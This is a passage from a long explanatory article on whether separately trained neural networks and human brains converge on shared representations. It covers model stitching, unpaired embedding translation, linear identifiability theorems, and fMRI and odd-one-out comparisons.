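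At layer 22, the same procedure gave 71.8%, well above either original network. Some of that gain could come from the stitch learning the task, so Mai and colleagues inserted an identical stitch into each network on its own. The joined networks still did better at every position, so extra capacity doesn't explain the whole gain. But the fact that a joined network beats both originals is also evidence that they carry different information.

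### What a successful stitch can hide

A linear map is much less rigid than a rotation. In a plane, a linear map plus a shift has six adjustable numbers, enough to send any three points that don't lie on a line to any other three. Suppose network A puts pictures of robins, crows and owls in three tight clusters, and network B does the same with tomatoes, plums and pears. A stitch can send the robins to B's tomatoes, the crows to its plums and the owls to its pears. B's last layers will then separate the three kinds of bird perfectly but label them as fruit. In a layer of 768 numbers, the same method can work for as many as 769 clusters.

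According to Mai and colleagues' summary, Smith, Mannering and Marcu argue in *Functional alignment can mislead* (2025) that successful stitching may largely reflect how networks form clusters, rather than agreement in meaning. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues gave an earlier warning in *Model Stitching* (2023). They joined late layers of one small image network to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy. They hypothesise that the stitch finds vectors that differ from those the second network's layers normally receive but happen to lead to similar results.

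Networks can also function alike while having different invariances, meaning that they ignore different features of their inputs. One tomato sorter might ignore the size of the fruit and another the colour of the crate. If every test photograph shows a medium tomato in a blue crate, either sorter could replace the other, although they treat different tomatoes as identical. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that two models can share invariances without being interchangeable, or be interchangeable without sharing them. It proposes fitting the stitch using inputs that the first network represents identically, which reduces the failures that Smith and colleagues reported.

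*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows theoretically that closer agreement between two models' similarity matrices puts a tighter upper limit on the error of a model stitched from them. However, a good stitch doesn't establish that the matrices agree closely.

### Describing inputs by landmarks

Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed a way to do without the trained stitch in 2022. They choose a set of inputs as anchors and describe every other input by its similarity to each of them. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, compares the anchors to landmarks on a map. With k anchors, the relative representation of an input x is

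r(x) = [sim(x, anchor 1), …, sim(x, anchor k)],

where sim is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The green and the ripe tomato from the earlier example can serve as anchors. In the camera sorter, the half-ripe tomato is at (4, 2), and its cosine similarities to the anchors are 0.80 and 0.87. In the odour sorter it is at (−2, 4), but the similarities are the same because a rotation preserves angles. The tomato therefore has the same description in both machines if these two similarities replace its coordinates.

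A classifier trained on A's relative representations should therefore work on B's without further training. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) tests this on pretrained vision models and finds that replacing cosine similarity with a distance along curved paths often improves accuracy. Since the method fits nothing to the second network, a flexible map can't explain the success. However, the method still needs paired examples to identify which vector in B belongs to each anchor.

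### How translation can work without pairs

The three tomatoes lie 3, 4 and 5 units apart in both sorters. If we remove the labels from both sets of points, we can still identify the half-ripe tomato in each, because it is opposite the longest side of the triangle. The lengths of the other two sides identify the remaining tomatoes. If all three sides were equal, every assignment of labels would fit equally well. Matching without pairs therefore requires both sets to have the same irregularity in their shape.

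Balestriero and LeCun prove a related limit. Many training methods push vectors towards a standard form in which every direction has the same spread and no two coordinates are correlated. Rotating such a set does not change its averages or correlations, so these statistics cannot identify the right rotation. Finer structure, such as the uneven layout of clusters, might identify it.

Machine translation researchers had already found by 2017 that they could align the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary. *Unsupervised Cross-Modal Alignment of Speech and Text Embedding Spaces* (2018) extends this method to spoken and written words. Vocabularies are a favourable case, though, because most words in one language have a counterpart in the other.

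### Translating between text encoders

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating between text encoders, which are models that give passages with similar meanings nearby vectors (embeddings). Vec2vec learns to translate between two encoders from a million embeddings from each, and the two sets have no passages in common. Each encoder has one adapter that leads into a shared network and another that leads back out, and training minimizes several penalties (losses).

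The adversarial loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors that the discriminator mistakes for genuine. This makes the translated collection as a whole resemble the genuine one, but individual passages can still end up in the wrong places. For example, the discriminator might well fail to detect that the translator had swapped passages about football with passages about opera.

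The cycle-consistency loss penalises any vector that fails to return to its starting point after a trip to the other space and back. If F₁ translates from A to B and F₂ from B to A, it is the average of

‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².

A swap can also satisfy the cycle loss if the return trip undoes it. Another loss therefore penalises changes in the inner products between pairs of vectors. If football lies nearer to tennis than opera does, swapping football and opera raises this loss. A reconstruction loss also penalises changes to a vector that enters the shared network and returns to its own space. All of these components seem necessary. In one test direction, the translator placed 91% of passages closest to their true counterpart, and removing any one of the cycle loss, the inner-product loss or the discriminator on the shared space reduced that to zero.

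The main experiments used five encoders with 109 to 278 million parameters. GTE, E5 and Stella all started from the pretrained network BERT, GTR from T5, and Granite from RoBERTa. The table gives the share of passages whose translation was closer to the correct vector than to any other of the 8,192 candidates. It also includes a control that copies each vector unchanged, and results for Dar's method, described below.

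| Test | Copying | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders that all started from BERT | 99–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Encoders with different starting networks | 0% | 82–100% | 96–100% |
| The same, on medical records | 0% | 1–60% | not tested |
| To or from CLIP | not applicable | 0–72% | not tested |

The BERT row is not evidence of translation, because copying works just as well. The results for the other 14 directions are impressive, because a random guess would be right only once in 8,192 tries. Jha and colleagues also translated between GTE and Qwen, a much larger encoder, with 88 to 92% accuracy among 1,024 candidates.

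The translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia passages. They worked well on most tweets but poorly on patient records. If one rotation related the two spaces everywhere, a translator that had found it would work on any text. Part of the drop occurs because the records are hard to tell apart. Copying vectors from Stella to E5 works for 99% of Wikipedia passages but only 59% of records. That difficulty can't explain the fall from 84% to 1% between GTR and E5. However, vec2vec's translator is a flexible network, and such networks often perform badly on unfamiliar inputs even when a simple rule exists.

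Training was also unstable. When the encoders were unrelated, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs, but someone with no pairs would have to recognise the good run without checking its matches.

### A nearly rigid translator

Dar replaced this machinery with something close to a rotation. His method, mini-vec2vec, sorts each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters, then looks for the pairing that best matches the similarities among one encoder's clusters to those among the other's. It repeats this 30 times to average out bad matches and uses the matched clusters as anchors for relative representations. These give each vector a rough partner, the average of its 50 nearest neighbours from the other encoder. The method then finds the best rotation for these rough pairs and refines it through many rounds of matching and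 refitting.

The method took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and used 60,000 sentences, while vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics card and two million sentences. Accuracy was at least 96% in every direction. For one pair of encoders, the method needed 30 clusters instead of 20 and still occasionally produced a worse solution, with about 90% accuracy.

This is better evidence of shared structure than vec2vec's own results, because a near-rotation can't rearrange clusters arbitrarily. A translated vector is closer to its true counterpart than to thousands of others, but the match is still far from exact. The average cosine similarity between the two was between 0.49 and 0.71, once Dar had subtracted the average vector. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies the same method to recordings from different people's brains.

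### Pictures and words

Images and text are a harder case, and the first successes came from very small problems. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, averaged a vision model's vectors over all pictures of a category, and a language model's vectors over several descriptions of that category. They searched for the pairing that best preserved the distances between categories. With ten categories there are 3,628,800 pairings, few enough to find the best one for certain. Using the best DINOv2 model, they matched 80% of the categories correctly on one collection of pictures and 100% on another.

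CIFAR-10 has ten categories, four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. A random pairing would get one right on average, and a system that could tell only vehicles from animals would get two. Accuracy of 80% therefore requires finer agreement, though only among ten everyday categories. For larger sets, Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairing to select categories whose distances agreed well. Accuracy was high for many such sets of fewer than 40 categories and declined as the sets grew. This shows that some larger sets can be matched, but not that an arbitrary set can be. The matching also depended on knowing which pictures belonged together. When automatic clusters replaced the labelled categories, the best result on CIFAR-10 fell to 51%.

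In a preliminary test, the agreement in distances fell steadily as the true pairing was gradually shuffled. According to a footnote, the results also hold for networks with random weights, so some of the agreement may come from the raw pictures and sentences and not from anything the networks learned.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these restrictions. It aligns individual images and captions from separate sets, with no pairs, labels or selected categories. Its method, GeoWarP, resembles Dar's but searches better for the matching between clusters, and the map is again essentially a rotation. The score is the share of candidates that land closer than the true match, so a perfect alignment scores 0 and a random one 0.5. GeoWarP averaged 0.154 over 21 pairs of vision and language models, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, while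 vec2vec was generally close to chance. A score of 0.154 means that, among 1,000 captions, about 154 wrong ones land closer than the right one. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, scores 0.0006.

The alignment is enough to sort pictures into broad kinds. On average it classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the images came from one collection and the captions from another, so no hidden pairing existed, the average error rose only to 0.236. This agrees with the finding that vision and language share coarse neighbourhoods but not fine ones.

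Schnaus and Dagès's team also reran vec2vec on text encoders. Its error averaged 0.41, not much better than chance, compared with 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec and 0.0000 for GeoWarP. The average includes failed runs, which is consistent with the instability that Jha and colleagues described. How well images align with text also varies, and CKA predicts where alignment will work. But computing CKA requires paired examples, so there is no reliable way yet to tell from unpaired data alone whether an alignment is possible.

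Balestriero and LeCun improved on earlier results on the same benchmark by changing the text encoder. In a test with 100 categories, the correct category was among the top five guesses for 64% of pictures, compared with at most 56% for the language models tested before. Their encoder never processed an image, but it learned from texts grouped by the web image they accompanied, so its training data already contained some information about which scenes are alike.

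### Agreement that a flexible map cannot explain

The results for text encoders are the most convincing. The map is nearly rigid, the passages on the two sides don't overlap, and there are thousands of candidates, so neither the map's flexibility nor luck plausibly explains the matches. But the encoders already had much in common, since they all learned to place similar passages close together, and the test passages on both sides came from one source. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and kind of data. The experiments support it in that form, at least for ordinary text.

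A rigid map between vision and language networks recovers broad kinds of scene and object but seldom the individual match. The near-perfect scores on ten categories don't extend to arbitrary larger sets. Ordinary stitching supports the weaker conclusion that one network can use information in another's vectors after conversion. By itself, it can't establish that the two networks organise that information alike.

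## Theorems on when similar predictions force similar representations

The agreement between separately trained networks needs explaining, because training rewards a network only for its output, and many different hidden layers lead to the same output. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections, for example, reorders the numbers in a vector without changing any prediction. Where one linear layer feeds another, a more drastic change is possible. If the first layer multiplies its output by an invertible matrix T and the next layer multiplies by the inverse of T, the network still computes the same function, but T can stretch one direction of the hidden layer a thousandfold. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) uses this fact to show that almost all of the best solutions for a deep linear network (one whose layers only compute weighted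 sums) fail to align with another network's. Good predictions alone therefore do not explain convergence, and theorists have to work out which features of a representation the predictions do fix.

### From equal predictions to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answered this for the last hidden layer of a large family of networks. A network in this family turns each input x into a vector f(x) and each possible answer y into a vector g(y), both with M coordinates. The inner product of the two vectors is the answer's score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

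p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, with the text so far as x and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as y. So do ordinary image classifiers.

Suppose that a second network, with vectors f\*(x) and g\*(y), gives exactly the same probabilities. Take two answers, a and b, and divide the probability of a by that of b. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

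log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

The left side is the same for both networks, so

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g\*(a) − g\*(b))·f\*(x).

This is one equation, and f(x) has M coordinates. Choose M pairs of answers, and make the difference vectors the columns of two square matrices, L and L\*. The M equations become

Lᵀ f(x) = L\*ᵀ f\*(x),

and if L and L\* are invertible,

f(x) = A f\*(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L\*ᵀ.

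Because the matrix A does not depend on x, a single invertible linear map takes every vector in one network to its counterpart in the other, even if the networks differ in depth and design. This property is called linear identifiability.

A linear map can still rearrange a good deal. Here are two sorters that grade tomatoes as green, half-ripe or ripe:

| | Sorter 1 | Sorter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "green" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
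| Answer "half-ripe" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Answer "ripe" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Tomato P | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Tomato Q | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Tomato R | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

For tomato Q, both sorters give the three answers scores of 0, 2 and 0, and for tomato R scores of 0, 2 and 2, so their predictions are identical. The map from the first sorter to the second takes (u, v) to (u, v − u). Perfect agreement in predictions guarantees that whatever a linear probe can read off one sorter, a suitably adjusted linear probe can read off the other. It doesn't guarantee equal distances or even a perfect neighbour score, since tomato P's nearest neighbour is Q in the first sorter and R in the second. Shi and colleagues arrange criteria of alignment in a lattice, an ordered structure, and attribute some of the conflicting conclusions about convergence to the use of different criteria.

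The derivation fails if L or L\* has no inverse. To exclude this, Roeder and colleagues assume a diversity condition, which requires the differences between answer vectors to include M vectors, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. That takes at least M + 1 answers. Suppose the sorters had only "green" and "ripe" to choose from, with answer vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0). Only a tomato's first coordinate would then affect the prediction. One sorter could use the second coordinate for weight and the other for the day of the week, and no linear map would relate their representations. Extra answers don't help if their vectors all lie in the same few directions. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version uses vectors of 768 numbers, so it has far more than the 769 answers required. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) report in *When Does Closeness in Distribution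 Imply Representational Similarity?* that a weaker form of the equivalence holds without the diversity condition.

Real networks never make exactly the same predictions, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how close the representations of trained networks come to being linearly related. Pairs of small networks trained on patches of photographs had more linearly similar representations with more training, more data and wider layers (from 64 to 8,192 units). Among four sizes of GPT-2, the last hidden layers were more strongly correlated than the three earlier layers tested. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last hidden layer.

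The theorem is less useful for explaining the similarity between vision and language models. It applies to networks that assign probabilities to the same answers for the same inputs, and a network that predicts words from text shares neither inputs nor answers with one that processes photographs.

### Similarity as co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues offer a different argument that does apply across kinds of data. They imagine a world as a sequence of events, each observable in several ways, for example as a photograph or as a word. Two observations made close together in time form a real pair, and two drawn independently form a random pair. A contrastive learner gives each observation a vector and learns to tell real pairs from random ones, using the inner product of the two vectors as its estimate of the log-odds that a pair is real.

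Suppose there are only three events, and the real pairs break down as follows, with the first observation in the rows and the second in the columns:

| | Rain | Puddle | Desert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20% | 18% | 2% | 40% |
| Puddle | 18% | 20% | 2% | 40% |
| Desert | 2% | 2% | 16% | 20% |

Rain followed by desert makes up 2% of real pairs. Among random pairs it makes up 40% × 20%, or 8%. If the learner trains on two real pairs for every random one, the odds that such a pair is real are 2 × 2 to 8, or 1 to 2, and the log-odds are −0.69. In general, the best possible estimate is

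log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance and negative when they do so less often. In the table it is 0.12 for rain and puddle and −1.39 for rain and desert. The constant depends on the mix of real and random pairs, and here it is log 2, or 0.69. If a learner reaches the optimum, the inner products of its vectors equal the PMI plus this constant.

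Now train one learner on photographs and another on words. If every event has exactly one photograph and one word, and no two events share either, both learners face the same table. Their inner products must then match, up to a constant, and the constant cancels from the distances:

distance² = PMI(a, a) + PMI(b, b) − 2 PMI(a, b).

Rain lies 0.46 from puddle and 2.09 from desert in both representations, so the two can differ only by a rotation and a shift. This is a much closer match than a general linear map would guarantee.

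The argument depends on the one-to-one correspondence. Suppose the language had a single word, "wet", for both rain and puddles. The word learner would have one vector where the photograph learner has two, and no rotation can turn one point into two. Photographs can also vary when the event doesn't. If rain could be photographed from the left or the right, and successive photographs usually came from the same side, the photograph learner would learn associations among left-hand pictures that have no counterpart in words. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only when every kind of observation preserves all the information about the event, and they give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of an idea that is easy to write but hard to photograph. For realistic cases they suggest, without proof, that alignment rises only to a cap set by the information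 the two signals share and by each model's capacity.

The learner also needs enough data and successful training, and the world must be smooth enough for suitable vectors to exist, since not every table of numbers is a table of inner products, though the one above is. Huh and colleagues present PMI as one candidate for the endpoint of convergence, and Bangachev and colleagues report that researchers have no consensus on what the endpoint is. In a small test on real data, Huh and colleagues arranged 20 colours twice, once by how often they occurred near each other in photographs and once by language models' vectors for their names. The two layouts were roughly the same. But the idealised argument implies equal distances in general, and measurements between vision and language models have found shared neighbours without shared distances. Either real captions and photographs don't match one-to-one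 closely enough, or real training doesn't reach the optimum.

### When predictions are only nearly equal

Linear identifiability assumes identical predictions, so its practical value depends on whether nearly identical predictions give nearly the same result. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p\*(y)],

averaged over inputs. It is zero when the predictions coincide, and ordinary training by prediction error pushes down the KL divergence between the data and the network. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks can have a KL divergence as small as one likes and still have representations that no linear map brings close.

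The reason is easiest to see with one picture of a truck:

| | Truck | Car | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Network 2 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

The KL divergence is only 0.0018, because it weights each disagreement by the probability of the answer. The derivation of the linear map uses unweighted differences between log-probabilities, and for car against horse the difference is 2.2 in one network and −2.2 in the other. If the two small probabilities were ten times smaller in both networks, the KL divergence would also be ten times smaller, but the differences would still be 2.2 and −2.2.

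The proof of Nielsen and colleagues builds on this. The answer vectors are arranged like the spokes of a wheel, with a cluster of input vectors near each spoke. A second network has the same spokes but assigns the answers to them in a different order, and each cluster moves with its answer. Both networks give the highest probability to the same answer for every input, and lengthening the spokes raises that probability without moving the clusters. In a simulation, lengthening the spokes from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the two sets of input vectors, after the best linear matching, never exceeded 0.001. A corollary is that two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have dissimilar representations.

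Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier with a two-dimensional last layer on CIFAR-10. Trucks and cars always ended up side by side, but in one run the trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), and their average correlation after linear matching was 0.55. The KL divergence between these runs was about 1.1, so the result is analogous to the theorem but not an instance of it. Two dimensions also leave very little room for ten clusters, so the effect may be weaker in wider layers.

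They also constructed a stricter distance between predictions, based on how log-probabilities vary. They proved that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in each representation. Because their dissimilarity measure runs from 0 to 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25 for M = 2, or below about 0.00065 for M = 768. Even the CIFAR-10 networks with two-dimensional representations were too far apart for the guarantee to apply.

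A simpler distance appears in a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*: the typical difference between two networks' scores before the softmax. When this is small enough, the representations must be nearly linearly related. A small KL divergence can guarantee a small score distance only if no answer's probability ever falls below some minimum τ, and then only through the bound

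(score distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the multiplier about 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 would still permit a squared score distance of more than 2,000.

The difference matters in distillation, where a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher". On a collection of images with labelled attributes, students trained to minimise KL divergence lost much of the attribute information that linear probes could recover from the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's scores preserved more of it. A network can therefore closely copy another's behaviour without copying the internal variables researchers hope to find.

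### Consistent representations and correct ones

Even if every retrained tomato sorter learned the same hidden variable, that variable might be days since flowering rather than ripeness. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run yields the same one, up to a simple transformation and perhaps a small error. It is structurally identifiable if every such run recovers a particular quantity that generated the data, with the same allowances. Linear identifiability is statistical, because its derivation does not involve what caused the tomatoes to look as they do.

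Nelson and colleagues extend the statistical kind to earlier layers. They assume that training fixes a network's final output and that the layers after the one of interest hardly change distances. Two runs must then agree at that layer up to a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error proportional to

√(2L + L²),

where 1 + L limits how much the later layers can locally stretch or squeeze distances. With no distortion (L = 0), the error is zero. It grows quickly at first, since L = 0.01 already gives a factor of 0.14, and L = 1 gives 1.73. The distortion in a large network is hard to measure, so researchers can seldom check how tight the guarantee is.

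They also compared four pairs of separately trained models, including language models and image models. After the best rotation and rescaling, corresponding vectors still differed on average by 10 to 21% of the diameter of the space. The best linear map reduced this to 4 to 18%. The models in most pairs shared a design and training data, which favours similarity, so these figures describe retraining rather than convergence between different kinds of network.

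Structural identifiability requires assumptions about the world as well as the network. In Nelson and colleagues' version, the hidden causes must be statistically independent and must not follow a bell curve, and the process that turns them into observations must roughly preserve distances. Sliding a white square across a black background preserves distances because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. It is much less clear that ripening preserves distances when it changes a tomato's colour and smell.

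### Three proposed pressures

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence (many tasks, capacity and simplicity), which they state as hypotheses, not theorems. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the theoretical work to support the many-tasks and simplicity hypotheses as still in progress.

Part of the hypothesis about tasks is true by logic. Any representation that is good enough for ten tasks is good enough for five of them, so adding tasks can never enlarge the set of adequate representations. Linear identifiability gives a precise example of the set shrinking. With two answers, a sorter's second coordinate was free, and a third answer fixed it. But once there are enough answers to satisfy the diversity condition, adding more cannot further narrow the set of possible linear maps. Extra tasks also cannot rule out the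 matrix T as long as the next layer can undo it. The smaller set may therefore still contain representations with very different distances.

The capacity hypothesis assumes that a single best representation exists. But a network large enough to express it can also express every stretched or reordered version that predicts equally well, so capacity alone does not explain why networks would converge on one. The experimental evidence is more encouraging. In addition to the results of Roeder and colleagues on width, Nielsen and colleagues found in 2025 that widening small networks from 16 to 256 units, on an artificial classification task, made both their predictions and their representations more similar. Neither experiment shows whether width itself or some side effect of training wide networks is responsible.

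That leaves a preference among equally good solutions, as the simplicity hypothesis proposes. Ziyin and Chuang prove that one such preference is enough to force similar representations in deep linear networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the average squared gradient. The gradient measures how much the error on an example changes when each weight changes slightly.

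A network with two weights that must multiply its input by 6 can use 1 and 6, 2 and 3, or √6 and √6. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the penalty is proportional to the sum of their squares, which is 37, 13 and 12 respectively. Equal weights minimize the penalty, so the hidden value is always √6 or −√6 times the input. In larger networks, the same penalty determines the hidden representations up to rotation and overall scale. If two deep linear networks of different widths and depths are trained on different invertible linear transformations of the same data, every layer of one then matches every layer of the other.

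Ziyin and Chuang say that this mechanism differs from those previously conjectured. As in the simplicity hypothesis, training selects among solutions that fit equally well, but it favours small gradients rather than simple functions, and the proof doesn't need this preference to strengthen with model size. The result also holds only under narrow conditions. The training answers must contain random noise that is independent of the input, because without any remaining error the gradients vanish for every solution and training favours none of them. If the errors depend on the input, as they normally would when a linear network approximates a more complicated relationship, the representations no longer match perfectly.

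## Comparisons with human brains and human judgements

The theorems on shared representations assume that the network design, the training objective or the process behind the data is known, and none of these is known for humans. Researchers therefore have to measure whether people organise things as networks do. They can record brain activity while people look at pictures or follow a story, and compare the recordings with a network's vectors for the same material. They can also ask people which things are alike and give a network the same questions.

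### Recordings, choices and their noise

Most recent brain studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. The usual design is an encoding model. People and a network receive the same stimuli, and researchers fit a linear map that predicts each voxel's response from the network's vectors. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses is the brain score. The map is as flexible as a linear stitch between two networks, so a good score likewise shows that the brain and the network share information, but not that they arrange it the same way. RSA is the stricter test because it fits no map.

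Brain scans are noisy, so showing the same person the same picture twice gives two different recordings. If the two recordings correlate at 0.36, a perfect model of the underlying response would correlate with either one at only √0.36, or 0.6. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. A raw correlation of 0.3 would then be half the ceiling.

To study human judgements, researchers often ask people to pick the odd one out of three objects. The third object supplies a context for comparing the other two. As *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains, people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine. The standard collection, THINGS, has 1,854 objects, which form about 1.06 billion triplets, and people have answered about 4.7 million of them. Because people disagree, the noise ceiling for predicting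 a single human answer is about 67%, compared with a third for guessing.

The choice of stimuli matters as much as the noise. Three objects drawn at random are usually as different as an abacus, a beetle and a bison, so the task mostly tests the coarse distinctions that even vision and language networks share. A network could do well on the task and still disagree with people about finer distinctions, such as those among three beetles.

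### Language models and brain scans

In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023, 22 of which used encoding models. They reasoned that if the Platonic hypothesis extends to brains, better networks should predict brain activity more accurately. They concluded that the evidence generally supports this, though not uniformly.

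Researchers disagree about how a language model's size affects its brain scores. Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth found that the scores rise with the logarithm of size, so each doubling adds about the same amount. But larger models usually have longer vectors, which give the linear map more inputs. When Yi-Chien Lin, Hongao Zhu and William Schuler compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. As with CKA, a trend with size means little until researchers rule out the effect of vector length.

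Skill at predicting text doesn't explain the scores either. According to the review, Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, align with the brain almost as well as models trained on billions, and that further gains in word prediction brought no closer match. Merlin and Toneva found that some alignment in language regions remains after controlling for individual words and prediction accuracy. So the models share something with the brain beyond vocabulary, but the match does not simply grow with competence, although the Platonic hypothesis suggests it would.

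López-Cardona and colleagues also report that the middle layers of a language model usually match the brain better than the last ones. This makes the match hard to explain by linear identifiability, since that theorem covers only the last hidden layer. The review draws qualitative conclusions because the studies used different recordings, brain regions and scores.

### One space for eight brains

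If brains and networks share a structure, different people's brains should share it as well. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* tests this with the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times each. The researchers trained a separate encoder for each person to reduce about 85,000 voxels to a vector of 128 numbers. The training used no information from other brains or from artificial networks. Each encoder learned to give similar vectors to repeated showings of the same photograph and different vectors to different photographs.

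They then looked for a rotation from each person's space to every other person's. They used Dar's method for text encoders and only photographs that the two people had not both seen. The method sometimes finds a bad rotation, so they ran it ten times per pair. To choose among the results without checking any matches, they required that rotating from person 1 to person 2 and on to person 3 give nearly the same result as rotating from 1 to 3 directly.

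The test used 515 other photographs that everyone had seen. The nearest vector in the second person's space belonged to the correct photograph 78% of the time, and 82% after the researchers adjusted all the rotations to fit one common space. The correct photograph ranked 2.11 on average, compared with 258 for guessing. Fitting the rotation with paired photographs, rather than without them, raised accuracy only slightly, to 88%.

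The result depends heavily on removing noise first. With the standard preprocessed recordings, the recording of one showing of a photograph could be matched to that of another showing to the same person only 7% of the time. With the encoder, the average was 82%, with a range of 62% to 99% across the eight people. The score between people was also 82%, but this is a coincidence, because that comparison averages the repeated showings and this one doesn't. All eight encoders had the same design and objective, and the study does not separate their contribution to the result from that of the brains.

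Even with the encoder, the distances matched less well than the photographs did, with RSA between two people averaging 0.63. For the two people whose photographs were almost always identifiable, RSA between repeated showings was only about 0.6, so noise accounts for at least part of the shortfall. Retrieval alone cannot show that one rotation relates two brains exactly.

Artificial networks matched people less closely than other people did. With paired examples, a nearly rigid map from a network's last layer to a person's space found the right photograph at most 29% of the time, and a flexible linear map 51%. People probably do resemble each other more than they resemble networks, but this comparison is biased in their favour because only the brains' vectors had passed through an encoder trained to tell photographs apart.

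### What drives the choice of the odd one out

An overall score does not show which features produce the agreement. To find them, researchers fit a vector to each object so that the vectors predict the choices. The probability that object k is the odd one out is

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)],

where xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ are the vectors of the three objects. Suppose there are just two dimensions:

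| Object | Food | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 1 |
| Plum | 2 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 2 |

The inner products are 4 for tomato and plum, 2 for tomato and fire engine, and 0 for plum and fire engine, so the fire engine is the odd one out 87% of the time. If we double all the numbers in the "red" column, the plum becomes the odd one out 98% of the time.

Rotating all the vectors would leave the inner products unchanged, so the choices alone can't determine the axes. The fitting method therefore favors vectors with no negative numbers and many zeros, properties that most rotations would destroy. The resulting axes are easy to name, but they depend on this preference as well as on the data. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the 66 axes that describe the human choices, including "animal-related" and "food-related", but also "long or thin" and "feminine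 (stereotypical)".

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the same 4.7 million triplets to two models. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. They then fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices:

| Choices made by | Accuracy of the 66 dimensions | Noise ceiling |
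|---|---|---|
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% |

These figures measure how well each set of dimensions predicts the choices it came from, not how well it agrees with people. To measure agreement, Du and colleagues compared the models' dimensions with the human ones. Of Gemini's 66 dimensions, 42 had a correlation above 0.4 with at least one human dimension, as did 31 of GPT-3.5's. This threshold is lenient, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance.

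The models lacked several of the human dimensions for colour and shape, such as "red", "black" and "tubular". GPT-3.5 instead had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. Written definitions often leave out colour, which might explain GPT-3.5's missing colour dimensions, but Gemini was given photographs and still lacked dimensions for red and black. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also reports that language models diverge from people on visual dimensions, based on vectors taken from inside the models.

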